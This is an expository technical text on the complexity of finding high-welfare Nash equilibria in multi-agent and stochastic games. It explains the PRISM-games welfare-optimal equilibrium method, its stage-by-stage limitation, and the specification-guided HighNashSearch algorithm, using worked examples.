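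Pareto optimality may be harder to decide than a threshold, because a single suitable equilibrium settles a threshold question, while a claim of Pareto optimality also requires a comparison with all the alternatives. Bhaduri's upper bounds are higher for Pareto optimality than for thresholds, except with Büchi objectives, where the problem stays in P, and Muller objectives, where it stays PSPACE-complete. He leaves the matching lower bounds open, so Pareto optimality might be no harder.

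Stronger guarantees also raise the cost:

- **Credible punishments.** For turn-based games with reachability or safety objectives, Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, list the constrained problem as NP-complete for Nash equilibria and PSPACE-complete for subgame-perfect ones.
- **Every equilibrium.** Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017), in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games*, study the non-cooperative problem. With Büchi objectives it is PSPACE-complete, whereas the cooperative version is in P. For a fixed number of agents, the non-cooperative problem is in P as well.

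### The best mixed equilibrium of a one-shot game

Randomised strategies make the search harder even in a game with a single round. If two agents have 100 actions each, an algorithm can find every pure equilibrium by checking 10,000 outcomes. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent can randomise over any non-empty subset of its actions, and each agent has about 10³⁰ such subsets. The hard part is finding the right ones. Once we know which actions each agent uses, a linear program can find the probabilities, because all the actions an agent uses must give it the same expected payoff and no other action may give more.

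Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-agent one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each agent at least a given payoff. Conitzer and Sandholm later proved that several related questions are also NP-hard, including whether some equilibrium gives one particular agent at least a given payoff and whether some equilibrium achieves at least a given total welfare. These results concern exact equilibria in games where the input lists every payoff.

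A designer might instead accept an ε-equilibrium whose welfare is close to the best that any exact equilibrium achieves. Hazan and Krauthgamer gave evidence that finding one is also hard, again for two agents and one round. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) reports their result that the task is as hard as finding a hidden clique of size C log n, for some constant C.

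A clique is a set of vertices in a graph that are all linked to one another. To hide one in a graph of n vertices, we link each pair with probability 1/2, then pick k vertices and add all the missing links between them. The task is to find those k vertices. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024), which extends Hazan and Krauthgamer's result to another equilibrium problem, notes that the largest clique to arise by chance has about 2 log n vertices. A slightly larger hidden clique can therefore be told apart from the chance ones, and an exhaustive search finds it in roughly n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰ for 1,000 vertices. The planted clique conjecture is that no algorithm is much faster.

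Nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture by late 2026. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no known polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n, and cites proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail. In November 2026, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) relied on the conjecture for public-key encryption, with cliques of size n^δ for some δ below 1/2.

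Hazan and Krauthgamer need a weaker assumption than the encryption scheme does, because their cliques are smaller and so harder to find. Anyone who could quickly find cliques of size C log n could also find the larger ones, by first deleting random vertices until only about C log n members of the clique remained.

### Undecidability in stochastic games

In games that combine many rounds with chance, finding a good equilibrium can be impossible as well as slow. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) studies turn-based games with finitely many states, in which chance determines some moves. Every such game with objectives of the types in the table has a pure Nash equilibrium with finite memory. An earlier algorithm computes one but, like EVE's existence check, may return an equilibrium in which every agent fails.

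Ummels and Wojtczak therefore ask whether some equilibrium lets a particular agent, agent 0, succeed with probability 1. The answer depends on which strategies the agents may use. In the undecidable cases below, no algorithm answers correctly for every game, even if each agent's only goal is to reach one of certain terminal states.

| Strategies | Deciding whether agent 0 can succeed with probability 1 |
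|---|---|
| Pure, without memory | typically NP-complete |
| Randomised, without memory | NP-hard, typically in PSPACE |
| Finite memory of any size | undecidable with 14 agents (13 if pure) |
| Unrestricted memory | undecidable with 10 agents (9 if pure) |

The proof for unrestricted memory encodes a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose memory is two whole numbers that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts. In the game, agents 0 and 1 simulate the machine's computation, and agent 0 stores a counter value i as the probability c = 1/2ⁱ.

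Eight other agents monitor the updates in pairs. At each step, one monitor in a pair can quit for a payoff of 1/3 and the other for 1/6, and if either quits, agent 0 fails. If they stay, their chances of success always add up to 1/2. Both are therefore willing to stay only if their chances are exactly 1/3 and 1/6. When the machine increases a counter, this requirement comes down to

1/4 − c/16 + c′/8 = 1/4,

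where c is the old probability and c′ the new one. The only solution is c′ = c/2, so the stored value rises by exactly 1. Agent 0 can succeed with probability 1 in an equilibrium precisely when the machine runs for ever.

Deciding whether some equilibrium reaches a given total welfare is also undecidable. Give each of the nine agents other than agent 0 a twin with the opposite objective and no moves. The twins cannot affect which profiles are equilibria, and each agent's probability of success and its twin's add up to 1. Total welfare is therefore 9 plus agent 0's probability of success, and it reaches 10 exactly when agent 0 succeeds with probability 1. An algorithm for the welfare threshold would thus decide whether agent 0 succeeds with probability 1 in some equilibrium, which is undecidable.

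Even without chance in the game itself, it can be undecidable whether an equilibrium exists when agents move simultaneously and may randomise. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) proves this for three agents who receive rewards only in terminal states and cannot see one another's actions. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011), by Ummels and Wojtczak, shows that with long-run average rewards the existence of a randomised equilibrium is undecidable, while the existence of a pure equilibrium is decidable even with constraints on the payoffs.

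Several restrictions make the stochastic problem decidable again. One is to specify for each agent whether it succeeds with probability 1 or 0. Ummels and Wojtczak solve this version in polynomial time for parity objectives with a bounded number of priorities. A designer can then try each set of agents to decide whether some equilibrium makes at least v agents certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail.

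Another restriction is to rule out memory, but exact payoffs can still be irrational, so a computer cannot store them exactly as fractions. In one of Ummels and Wojtczak's games, which has a probability p as a parameter, the highest payoff that one agent can get while agent 0 succeeds for certain is √p, which is irrational when p = 1/2. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) therefore looks for an ε-equilibrium that satisfies the payoff constraints up to an error of ε.

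Brice changes the agents' attitude to risk instead. The constrained problem becomes NP-complete if every agent is either extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-seeking, though few designers would want to make that assumption.

Approximation also helps when agents have memory, because the undecidability proof relies on the monitors' chances being exactly 1/3 and 1/6. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) considers games that end with probability 1 whatever the agents do. The exact constrained problem is undecidable even for these games, but an approximate version is decidable.

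## Computing welfare-optimal equilibria in stochastic games with PRISM-games

PRISM-games is a tool that checks properties of stochastic games and synthesises strategies for them. It lets a designer specify social welfare as the sum of the agents' objectives, and searches for an equilibrium with the highest sum. To keep the problem manageable, it accepts approximate equilibria, restricts the games it considers, and builds the equilibrium one stage at a time. Because it keeps the best equilibrium at each stage, the result can have a much lower sum than the best equilibrium of the whole game.

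Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues introduced the method for two groups of agents in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018). They added equilibria that minimise a total cost in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020), which also describes the implementation in PRISM-games 3.0. They extended the method to three or more groups in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020).

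### Writing welfare as a sum

The user describes each agent with guarded commands, much as in EVE, except that a command can have several possible outcomes, each with a given probability. The user can also attach rewards or costs to states and actions.

The tool's specification language is a temporal logic called rPATL. Suppose two robots cross a grid in opposite directions, and each wants to reach its goal within ten steps without crashing. The designer can write:

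⟨⟨rbt₁ : rbt₂⟩⟩ max=? ( P[¬crash U≤10 goal₁] + P[¬crash U≤10 goal₂] )

Each robot wants to maximise its own probability of reaching its goal within ten steps without crashing first. The formula gives the sum of the two probabilities in a subgame-perfect equilibrium that maximises this sum. Replacing "max=?" with "max≥1.8" turns the formula into a yes-or-no condition that the sum is at least 1.8.

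The colon separates coalitions. The agents in a coalition share one objective and act as a single agent, and every agent must belong to a coalition. The objectives must be either all probabilities or all expected rewards. A reward can be the amount at step k, the total over k steps, or the total until the game reaches a target. For quantities to be minimized, such as time or energy, "min" replaces "max".

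Welfare here is the utilitarian sum, but with reward objectives the designer can weight the agents. Doubling all of one agent's rewards leaves its incentives unchanged and makes it count twice in the total. (The tool also supports correlated equilibria and a fairness criterion.)

The designer's formula in EVE can be a property that no agent cares about, but rPATL's sum includes only the coalitions' own objectives. With three or more coalitions, a designer could get round this by adding an agent with no moves and giving it the designer's objective. The extra agent cannot affect which profiles are equilibria, but its objective counts towards the total. That objective is only one term among several, so the tool may select an equilibrium that lowers it if the other terms gain more, whereas EVE treats the designer's formula as a strict requirement.

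### Turning each state into a one-shot game

An example adapted from the 2018 paper by Kwiatkowska and colleagues shows how the algorithm works. Two users share a radio channel for two time slots, and each has enough energy for one transmission. A transmission always succeeds if the other user is silent, and succeeds with probability 0.5 if both transmit at once. Each user wants to maximise the probability that its message gets through.

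The algorithm starts at the end. With one slot left and neither user having transmitted, the users face this one-shot game:

| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| User 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Transmitting is better whatever the other user does, so the only equilibrium is for both to transmit. The algorithm stores (0.5, 0.5) as the value of this state.

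It then moves back one slot. The payoffs are now the values of the states the actions lead to. If exactly one user transmits, its message gets through and the other user has the channel to itself in the next slot, so both get 1. If both wait, they reach the state above and get 0.5 each.

| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| User 1 waits | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

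This game has three equilibria. In two of them one user transmits and the other waits, for a total of 2. In the third, each user tosses a coin and gets 0.75, for a total of 1.5. The algorithm keeps an equilibrium with a total of 2 and records its actions as part of the strategies.

In general, if vᵢ(s′) is agent i's stored value at state s′ with one step fewer to go, its payoff for the joint action a at state s is

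zᵢ(a) = Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · vᵢ(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′ and δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability of moving to s′. If the objective is an accumulated reward, the algorithm adds the reward for the current step.

Once one agent's outcome is settled, the algorithm stops computing equilibria and assumes that both agents do whatever is best for the agent whose outcome is still open. This reduces the rest of the game to a Markov decision process, a model with chance but only one decision-maker, which is much easier to solve. The assumption is consistent with equilibrium because the settled agent loses nothing by helping, though it has no incentive to help either. In the corridor example, the first robot through would always open the door for the second. This is reasonable if one designer programs both robots, but less so if they belong to competitors.

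### Finding the best equilibrium of a one-shot game

To find the best equilibrium, PRISM-games first finds all of them. For two coalitions, it uses a method called labelled polytopes. A pair of mixed strategies, one for each coalition, is an equilibrium if every action is either unused or a best reply to the other coalition's strategy. The strategies to which a given action is a best reply form a polytope (a region bounded by flat surfaces), and so do the strategies that leave a given action unused, so linear inequalities can describe all the conditions.

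PRISM-games passes the inequalities to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical combination of constraints. Whenever the solver finds an equilibrium, the tool excludes the combination of actions it uses and runs the solver again, until no solution is left. The tool then selects the equilibrium with the highest total. If several tie, it takes the one that is best for the coalition listed first.

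The number of actions matters a great deal. Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed the faster of two solvers on randomly generated one-shot games in 2020:

| Actions per agent | Equilibria | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 27 | 46 |
| 16 | 81 | 2,370 |

A harder "dispersion game" with 12 actions per agent had 523,251 equilibria and took 6,368 seconds. Because the algorithm solves a one-shot game in almost every state at every step, it is practical only if the agents have few actions to choose from at a time.

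With three or more coalitions, the conditions are no longer linear, because the expected payoff of an action involves products of the other agents' probabilities. As Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in their 2022 overview, the tool then goes through every combination of action sets the agents might use and solves a nonlinear optimisation problem for each. Three agents with three actions each have 7³ = 343 such combinations.

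The paper on three or more coalitions illustrates the setting with a public good game. Three investors each have €10 and can invest none, half or all of it. The game multiplies the total investment by a factor f and divides the result equally, so if investor i puts in kᵢ, its profit is

uᵢ = (f/3)(k₁ + k₂ + k₃) − kᵢ.

With f = 2, each euro invested returns only 67 cents to the investor. The only equilibrium is for nobody to invest, so even the welfare-optimal equilibrium gives a total profit of 0, although full investment would give 30.

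With f = 3, each euro returns exactly one euro to its investor. An investor's choice therefore doesn't affect its own profit, and every combination of investments is an equilibrium. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list only two, one where everybody invests everything and one where nobody invests. The best equilibrium has a total profit of 60, and the tool's rule selects it even though no investor gains from its own investment.

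### Objectives without a deadline

If there is no deadline, the algorithm has no last step to start from. It uses value iteration instead. It computes the values for a horizon of one step, then two, then three, and stops when the total hardly changes any more. The method requires two conditions to hold from every state and under every strategy profile:

- If an objective has the form "φ₁ until φ₂", the game reaches with probability 1 a state where φ₂ holds or φ₁ fails, so that the outcome is settled.
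- If an objective is a reward accumulated until a target, the game reaches the target with probability 1.

Standard graph algorithms can check both conditions. If the conditions don't hold, the values may oscillate for ever. The robots satisfy the first condition because they can only choose moves towards their goals, so they eventually arrive or crash. The radio channel without a deadline violates it, since both users could wait for ever. Kwiatkowska and colleagues had to modify some of their earlier models to meet the conditions.

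Their main theorem is that, for every ε > 0, the strategies form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium after enough iterations. The theorem does not give the number of iterations needed, and the tool's stopping rule does not bound the error. Users can still check the result afterwards, because once the other strategies are fixed, finding one agent's best deviation is a single-agent problem. In the case studies without a deadline, Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed ε for the synthesised strategies and always got 0. With a deadline, the computation is exact and needs neither condition.

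### What "optimal" means over several stages

The theorem also states that the equilibrium is welfare-optimal. A game with two stages puts this to the test. In the first stage, the agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

They see the result and then play a coordination game:

| | B goes left | B goes right |
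|---|---|---|
| A goes left | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A goes right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent's payoff is the sum over both stages. The game always ends after two steps, so it meets the conditions of the theorem.

The algorithm begins with the coordination game, which has three equilibria: both agents go left, both go right, or both randomise and get 0.75 each. The algorithm keeps the first, with payoffs (3, 3). It then adds 3 to every payoff of the first stage, which gives (6, 6) for mutual cooperation, (4, 4) for mutual defection, and 7 for the defector and 3 for the other agent if only one defects. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both agents defect, for a total payoff of 8.

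In a better equilibrium, both agents cooperate in the first stage, then go left in the second stage if both cooperated and right otherwise. An agent that defects gets 4 + 1 = 5 instead of 3 + 3 = 6, so neither agent gains by defecting. The threat to go right is credible because going right is an equilibrium of the second stage, so the profile is subgame-perfect. The two agents' payoffs total 12, the most possible in this game.

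The algorithm misses this equilibrium because it chooses (3, 3) for the second stage before it solves the first, so the agents' first-stage actions cannot affect how they play the second. Recording those actions in the state does not help, since the algorithm would choose (3, 3) in every version of the second stage.

The same thing happens in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma introduced at the beginning. Trigger strategies give a total of 15, but value iteration finds mutual defection in every round, for a total of 10.

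By the definitions in the papers, the right answer to the two-stage game is 12. In 2018, Kwiatkowska and colleagues defined a welfare-optimal equilibrium of a one-shot game as one whose total is at least as high as any other equilibrium's, and they adopted the same definition for stochastic games. In their 2022 overview, they also require the total to be "maximal over all equilibria". Strategies in these papers can depend on the whole history, so they can include the threat. The 2020 proof relies on the inference that the whole profile is optimal because the algorithm picks a welfare-optimal equilibrium in each one-shot game. The two-stage game is a counterexample to that inference.

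If the total had to be the highest possible after every history, as "subgame-perfect" might suggest, the two-stage game would have no solution. The only way to reach 12 is to threaten a worse second stage, and carrying out that threat would not be optimal in the second stage.

The algorithm computes an equilibrium that is optimal in a weaker sense. At each state, it finds the highest total among equilibria that are consistent with its choices for later states. This criterion has some merit if the agents can talk before the second stage. After a defection, both would rather go left than carry out the punishment, so they may well agree to go left. Economists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if the agents would not agree to abandon it in this way. But robots with fixed software do not renegotiate, and for them the algorithm gives up a third of the achievable welfare.

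The reported total is therefore only a lower bound on the total of the best equilibrium, apart from numerical error. If the tool finds an equilibrium with a total of at least 8, such an equilibrium exists, but if it reports that none reaches 10, one may still exist. For costs, the reported total is an upper bound on the lowest achievable cost.

The total can even depend on the order in which the user lists the agents. Suppose agent A can stop the game, which gives A 2 and B 5, or continue to a second stage where the two best equilibria have payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3). The tool breaks the tie in favour of the agent listed first. If A is listed first, A expects 3 from continuing, so it continues and the total is 4. If B is listed first, A expects only 1 from continuing, so it stops and the total is 7.

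Finding the true optimum would take much more work, because the algorithm would have to keep every equilibrium of the later stages instead of one. In the two-stage game, any of the three second-stage equilibria can follow each of the four first-stage outcomes. The algorithm would therefore have to solve 3⁴ = 81 versions of the first stage, and the number grows quickly with further stages.

### Case studies from 2018 and 2020

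The case studies compare equilibria with the older analysis in PRISM-games, which treats the other coalition as hostile. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that at least one coalition did better in equilibrium in every case study. The other coalition did worse in only one, where the gains far outweighed the losses.

**Robot coordination.** Two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid and try to swap places. Each can move horizontally, vertically or diagonally towards its goal, but with probability 0.25 it moves in a neighbouring direction instead. The robots crash if they enter the same cell.

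If robot 2 is hostile, it tries to make robot 1 fail, including by crashing into it. The table shows the probability that robot 1 reaches its goal without crashing when there is no time limit.

| Grid | Robot 2 hostile | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10×10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20×20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

In equilibrium, robot 2 also succeeds with probability 1, so the two robots' success probabilities total 2. No equilibrium could have a higher total, so choosing stage by stage does not reduce it here. But only the figure computed by assuming that robot 2 is hostile holds whatever robot 2 does.

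With a tight time limit, the robots cannot avoid each other so easily. If there is only time to follow the diagonal, both do so, and on grids with an odd side length they are likely to crash. If there is slightly more time, the best equilibrium on these grids has one robot follow the diagonal while the other takes a longer route and is more likely to run out of time. This raises the total but gives the robots unequal chances of success. Neither robot would switch, because the one on the longer route would risk a crash by returning to the diagonal, and the one on the diagonal would risk running out of time by leaving it.

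The next table gives the time in seconds to analyse the version with a time limit equal to the grid's side length. The experiments ran in 2020 on a 2.1 GHz processor with 16 GB of memory, and the times exclude building the model.

| Grid | States | Transitions | Robot 2 hostile | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 226 | 6,610 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 8×8 | 3,970 | 201,650 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 12×12 | 20,450 | 1,221,074 | 7.3 | 12 |
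| 16×16 | 65,026 | 4,198,450 | 41 | 57 |
| 24×24 | 330,626 | 23,049,650 | 232 | 1,740 |

Equilibria for objectives without a time limit can take much longer to compute. When each robot instead tried to minimise its expected number of steps, finding an equilibrium on the 16×16 grid took 55 minutes, compared with less than two minutes for the hostile version.

The number of states alone is a poor predictor of running time. The largest model in the 2020 experiments had 3.3 million states and described three users sending packets over a shared channel. PRISM-games found an equilibrium in only about 48 minutes because each coalition had just one available action in nearly all states.

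**Medium access control.** The larger versions of the radio channel give each user energy for several transmissions. In the 2018 experiments with two users, both always transmitted when there were few slots. They took turns when there were more, and both did better until their limited energy prevented further improvement. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show the gain only in charts, but it can be worked out by hand for the two-slot example above. User 1 succeeds with probability 1 in the best equilibrium, whereas against a hostile user 2 it can guarantee a probability of only 0.75, by tossing a coin to decide when to transmit.

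The 2020 version has three users, two of whom form a coalition. Each side maximises the number of messages it expects to send in 25 slots. The analysis took 66 seconds for a model with 10,591 states and 565 seconds for one with 150,226.

**Power control.** Two phones choose how strongly to transmit. A stronger signal improves a phone's connection but drains its battery faster and interferes with the other phone. Each phone maximises its total transmission quality until its battery is empty. A model with 32,812 states took 69 seconds in 2018. In 2020, with a faster solver, a model with the same number of transitions took 16 seconds.

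If one phone raises its power, it gains more than the other loses, but if both do, both lose. The equilibrium with the highest total payoff therefore gives one phone a better connection than the other. Because the phones are interchangeable, reversing their roles gives another equilibrium with the same total, so the sum of payoffs can't be used to choose between them.

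## Searching for high-welfare equilibria guided by specifications: the HighNashSearch algorithm

HighNashSearch, which Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs only a simulator of the system, whereas PRISM-games needs every transition probability as input. The simulator takes a state and a joint action and returns a next state drawn with the right probabilities. The user also supplies an objective for each agent and a tolerance ε. The algorithm searches for an ε-Nash equilibrium with high social welfare, measured as the agents' average probability of success.

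HighNashSearch first trains strategy profiles in which all agents cooperate, without considering their incentives to deviate. It does this using reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards by trial and error. It then ranks the profiles by welfare and, starting with the highest, checks whether the threat of punishment would keep every agent from deviating. The algorithm returns the first profile that passes, along with the punishments. Because it evaluates complete profiles, it doesn't fix an equilibrium for the later stages before considering the earlier ones, as PRISM-games does.

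### Four cars at an intersection

The running example in the 2022 paper has four cars. Blue, green and orange drive west in single file, with blue in front. Black drives south and has to cross their road. At each step, every car either moves forward or stays where it is. No car may crash, and each has its own goal:

- Black: cross before green and orange.
- Blue: cross before black, and stay a car length ahead of green and orange.
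- Green: cross before black.
- Orange: cross before black.

Black and green cannot both succeed, because each has to cross before the other. The same is true of black and orange. At most three cars can therefore succeed (blue, green and orange), for a welfare of 3/4. If black succeeds, only blue can also succeed, for a welfare of 1/2.

To trace the algorithm by hand, we assume that moves never fail. We number the positions on each road so that 1 is the intersection, 0 is just past it and higher numbers are further back. Black and blue start at 2, green at 4 and orange at 5. The empty position between blue and green is the car length that blue aims to keep.

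### Writing the objectives in SPECTRL

Users write objectives in SPECTRL, a small language for describing tasks. It builds an objective φ out of conditions b that are true or false of a single state. Jothimurugan and colleagues define four constructs:

- **achieve b**: the run reaches a state where b holds.
- **φ ensuring b**: the run satisfies φ, and b holds in every state.
- **φ₁; φ₂**: the run splits into an earlier part that satisfies φ₁ and a later part that satisfies φ₂.
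- **φ₁ or φ₂**: the run satisfies at least one of the two.

Black's objective is then

achieve (black is across, green and orange are not) ensuring (black does not crash),

and blue's is

achieve (blue is across, black is not) ensuring (blue does not crash and stays a car length ahead of green and orange).

The "ensuring" condition covers the whole run, so black also fails if it crashes after crossing.

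Every run ends after a fixed number of steps, H, so SPECTRL, unlike LTL, cannot require that something happen infinitely often. The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) explains why some such limit is necessary. Without one, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal strategy after a number of samples fixed in advance, unless it has more information about the transition probabilities.

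A variant of their argument has a robot that must commit to waiting at one of two doors. One never opens, and the other opens with a probability of one in a billion at each step. If the robot can wait for ever, its chance of success is 1 at the right door and 0 at the wrong one, but no fixed number of samples is enough to tell the doors apart, because the opening probability could always be smaller. With a limit of 100 steps, the right door opens with a probability of only about one in ten million, so choosing the wrong door reduces the robot's chance of success by almost nothing.

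### From objectives to subgoals

HighNashSearch turns each objective into a graph of subgoals. Each vertex stands for a set of states, and each edge for the task of getting from one set to another without breaking a safety condition. The graph has no cycles, and every path from the start to a final vertex is one way to satisfy the objective.

Each car's graph has a single edge. Black's leads from the start to the states in which black is across and green and orange are not. Sequences and choices produce larger graphs. In the tutorial, a warehouse robot has to visit one of two corners, C₁ or C₂, and then go to room B, avoiding obstacles throughout:

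((achieve C₁ or achieve C₂); achieve B) ensuring (no obstacle).

This graph has four edges, two from the start to the corners and two from the corners to B. It reflects only the objective, so it includes an edge from C₂ to B even though the warehouse has no direct route from one to the other. A learning algorithm discovers that the route is missing only when it tries to learn that edge.

For a group of agents, HighNashSearch combines their graphs. A vertex of the combined graph records how far each agent has got. Along an edge, at least one agent reaches its next subgoal while everyone in the group keeps to their safety conditions. The graph for black and blue has four vertices (neither has succeeded, only black, only blue, both), and three paths lead from the first to the last:

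- Black reaches its subgoal and then blue does. This is impossible, because blue has to cross before black.
- Blue reaches its subgoal and then black does. This works.
- Both reach their subgoals along a single edge, in either order. This works too, if blue crosses first.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run that follows such a path to the end satisfies the specification of every agent in the group. The four cars cannot all succeed, so a single graph for all of them would be useless. The algorithm therefore builds a graph for each non-empty group of agents (15 groups for four cars) and looks for profiles that satisfy that group's specifications, whether or not the other agents succeed.

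This restriction makes the search possible. By the paper's estimate, a game with 16 joint actions, 100 states and 10 steps has at least on the order of 16 to the power 10¹⁸ deterministic profiles. But the number of paths depends only on the number of agents and their objectives, so it stays the same if the road gets longer or the cars get more time.

### Training and ranking the profiles

The algorithm trains one profile for each edge and chains them together, rather than training one for each path, because many paths share edges. This saves little in the graph for all four cars, which has 65 edges and 75 paths. If each car had two subgoals in sequence, the graph would have 544 edges but 23,917 paths.

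*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of learning for a single agent. Its algorithm, DIRL, searches the graph for the single best path, much as a route planner searches a map. HighNashSearch keeps every path, because the best path for cooperating agents may fail the check for deviations.

To train an edge, the algorithm treats all the agents as one learner that chooses their joint action. The learner gets a reward of 1 if the run achieves the edge and 0 otherwise. For the group of blue, green and orange, achieving the edge means that the three cars cross ahead of black, as their objectives require. The learner also controls black, so it learns to keep black parked.

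Training on a later edge has to start where earlier edges end, so the algorithm trains the edges in order and records the final states of each. If several edges lead to the same vertex, it starts training the next edge from an average of their final states. One edge profile can then be used for several paths, although it may not be the best choice for any of them.

All this assumes a simulator that can restart from any state it has already visited, which a real car cannot do. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that shares its title with the tutorial, Jothimurugan (2023) suggests that in DIRL the agent can instead follow the strategies it has learned so far until it reaches the subgoal, and continue training from there. Jothimurugan also notes that a path fixes the next subgoal in advance, even though a subgoal covers many states and the best way to continue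 may depend on which of them the agent has reached.

To follow a path, the agents use the first edge's profile until they achieve that edge, then switch to the next edge's profile, so they only need to remember which edge they are on. The algorithm simulates each path's profile repeatedly, estimates the probability of success for every agent, including those outside the group, and ranks the profiles by the average of these probabilities. In the top-ranked profile for the four cars, blue, green and orange cross while black waits, which gives a welfare of 3/4.

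### Adding punishments

J_j(π) denotes agent j's probability of success under profile π. Because the algorithm trained π for cooperation, an agent whose specification is not satisfied under π may well gain by deviating. HighNashSearch therefore tries to add punishments. If agent j is the first to deviate, each other agent i switches from π to a punishment strategy τᵢⱼ. If several agents deviate in the same step, a fixed rule picks one of them to punish.

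The profile is deterministic, so any action other than the prescribed one is a deviation. To detect one, the agents need to see one another's actions and not just the results. In the paper's simulations, a car that tries to move stays put with probability 0.05, so the other agents cannot always tell from its position alone whether it tried.

The algorithm can compute the punishments for each deviator separately because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one agent at a time. If black deviates, the other cars never use the punishments prepared for green, so changing those punishments cannot affect what black gains. For the four cars, the algorithm solves four games, one per potential deviator, and obtains twelve punishment strategies.

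The value of agent j's zero-sum game against the others is the best that j can achieve by deviating:

dev_j = min over τ, max over π′ of Pr(run satisfies φⱼ),

where τ ranges over the others' punishments against j, and π′ ranges over j's own strategies. If this value exceeds J_j(π) by more than ε, no punishment can deter j. If it doesn't for any agent, the best punishments turn π into an ε-Nash equilibrium.

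The game differs from an ordinary zero-sum game in one respect, because the punishers have to follow π until j deviates. The algorithm builds this rule into the states. Each state of the new game records four things:

- the state of the original game;
- the agents' current edge on the path;
- how far j has got with its objective;
- whether j has deviated yet.

Until j deviates, the game ignores whatever the punishers choose and uses the actions that π prescribes.

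### Turning an objective into rewards

The algorithm solves these games by value iteration, which needs a reward that depends on the current state. But whether black has succeeded also depends on the past, because black must cross the intersection before green and orange.

A reward machine, which is a finite automaton that reads the run step by step and issues rewards, solves this problem. Black's machine can have three states: waiting, succeeded and crashed. It issues +1 when it moves from waiting to succeeded, and −1 when it moves from succeeded to crashed. If green crosses first, the machine stays in waiting and black receives no reward.

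The rewards add up to 1 if the run satisfies black's objective and to 0 otherwise, so black's expected total reward equals its probability of success. Every SPECTRL objective has such a machine, but its number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the objective.

### Estimating the model and testing for deviations

Value iteration also needs transition probabilities, which the algorithm estimates by sampling. Starting from the initial state, it tries every joint action K times and counts how often each next state follows. It adds any new states to a queue and samples from each in the same way until the queue is empty. It makes these estimates only once, because every game for every profile can use them.

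The algorithm then works backwards from the last step, as PRISM-games does when there is a deadline. At each state it solves a one-shot game between j and the punishers. These games are zero-sum, so each has a single value, which the algorithm can find with a linear program. It therefore never has to choose between equilibria with different payoffs, which is where PRISM-games goes wrong.

The result is an estimate of dev_j for each agent. HighNashSearch accepts the profile if

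estimated dev_j ≤ J_j(π) + ε − δ

for every agent j. The precision δ is the largest error the user is willing to allow in the estimate, and subtracting it makes the test stricter by that amount. Suppose ε = 0.06, δ = 0.01 and an agent succeeds with probability 0.5 under π. The agent passes if the estimate is at most 0.55. Its true best result is then at most 0.56, so it gains no more than 0.06 by deviating.

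### Why the profile with the highest welfare fails

The table traces the cars' positions under the profile that satisfies everyone except black. The last column shows what black can do instead.

| Step | Blue | Green | Orange | Black waits | Black deviates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If black waits, green and orange cross ahead of it and black fails. But black can enter the intersection just as blue leaves it. The other cars discover the deviation only at step 2, when black is already in the intersection and green is still one position short of it. Whether green then follows black in or stays where it is, black is across at step 3, before green and orange.

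Black's best result is therefore 1, compared with 0 under the profile. This gain exceeds any tolerance below 1, so the algorithm rejects the profile. Black can gain this because of the gap behind blue, which blue's own objective requires.

In a lower-ranked profile, blue crosses first, black follows, and green and orange wait. Black is across at step 3. Green needs at least four steps to cross and orange at least five, so neither can get across before black. Blue and black already succeed, so they have nothing to gain. The profile therefore passes the equilibrium check, with a welfare of 1/2. In the paper's example, the algorithm also ends with an equilibrium in which black and blue succeed.

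### What the guarantee covers

HighNashSearch has a probabilistic soundness guarantee. For any failure probability p with 0 < p ≤ 1, any ε > 0 and any δ with 0 < δ < ε, with probability at least 1 − p, any profile that HighNashSearch returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The failure probability covers the chance that the samples are unrepresentative.

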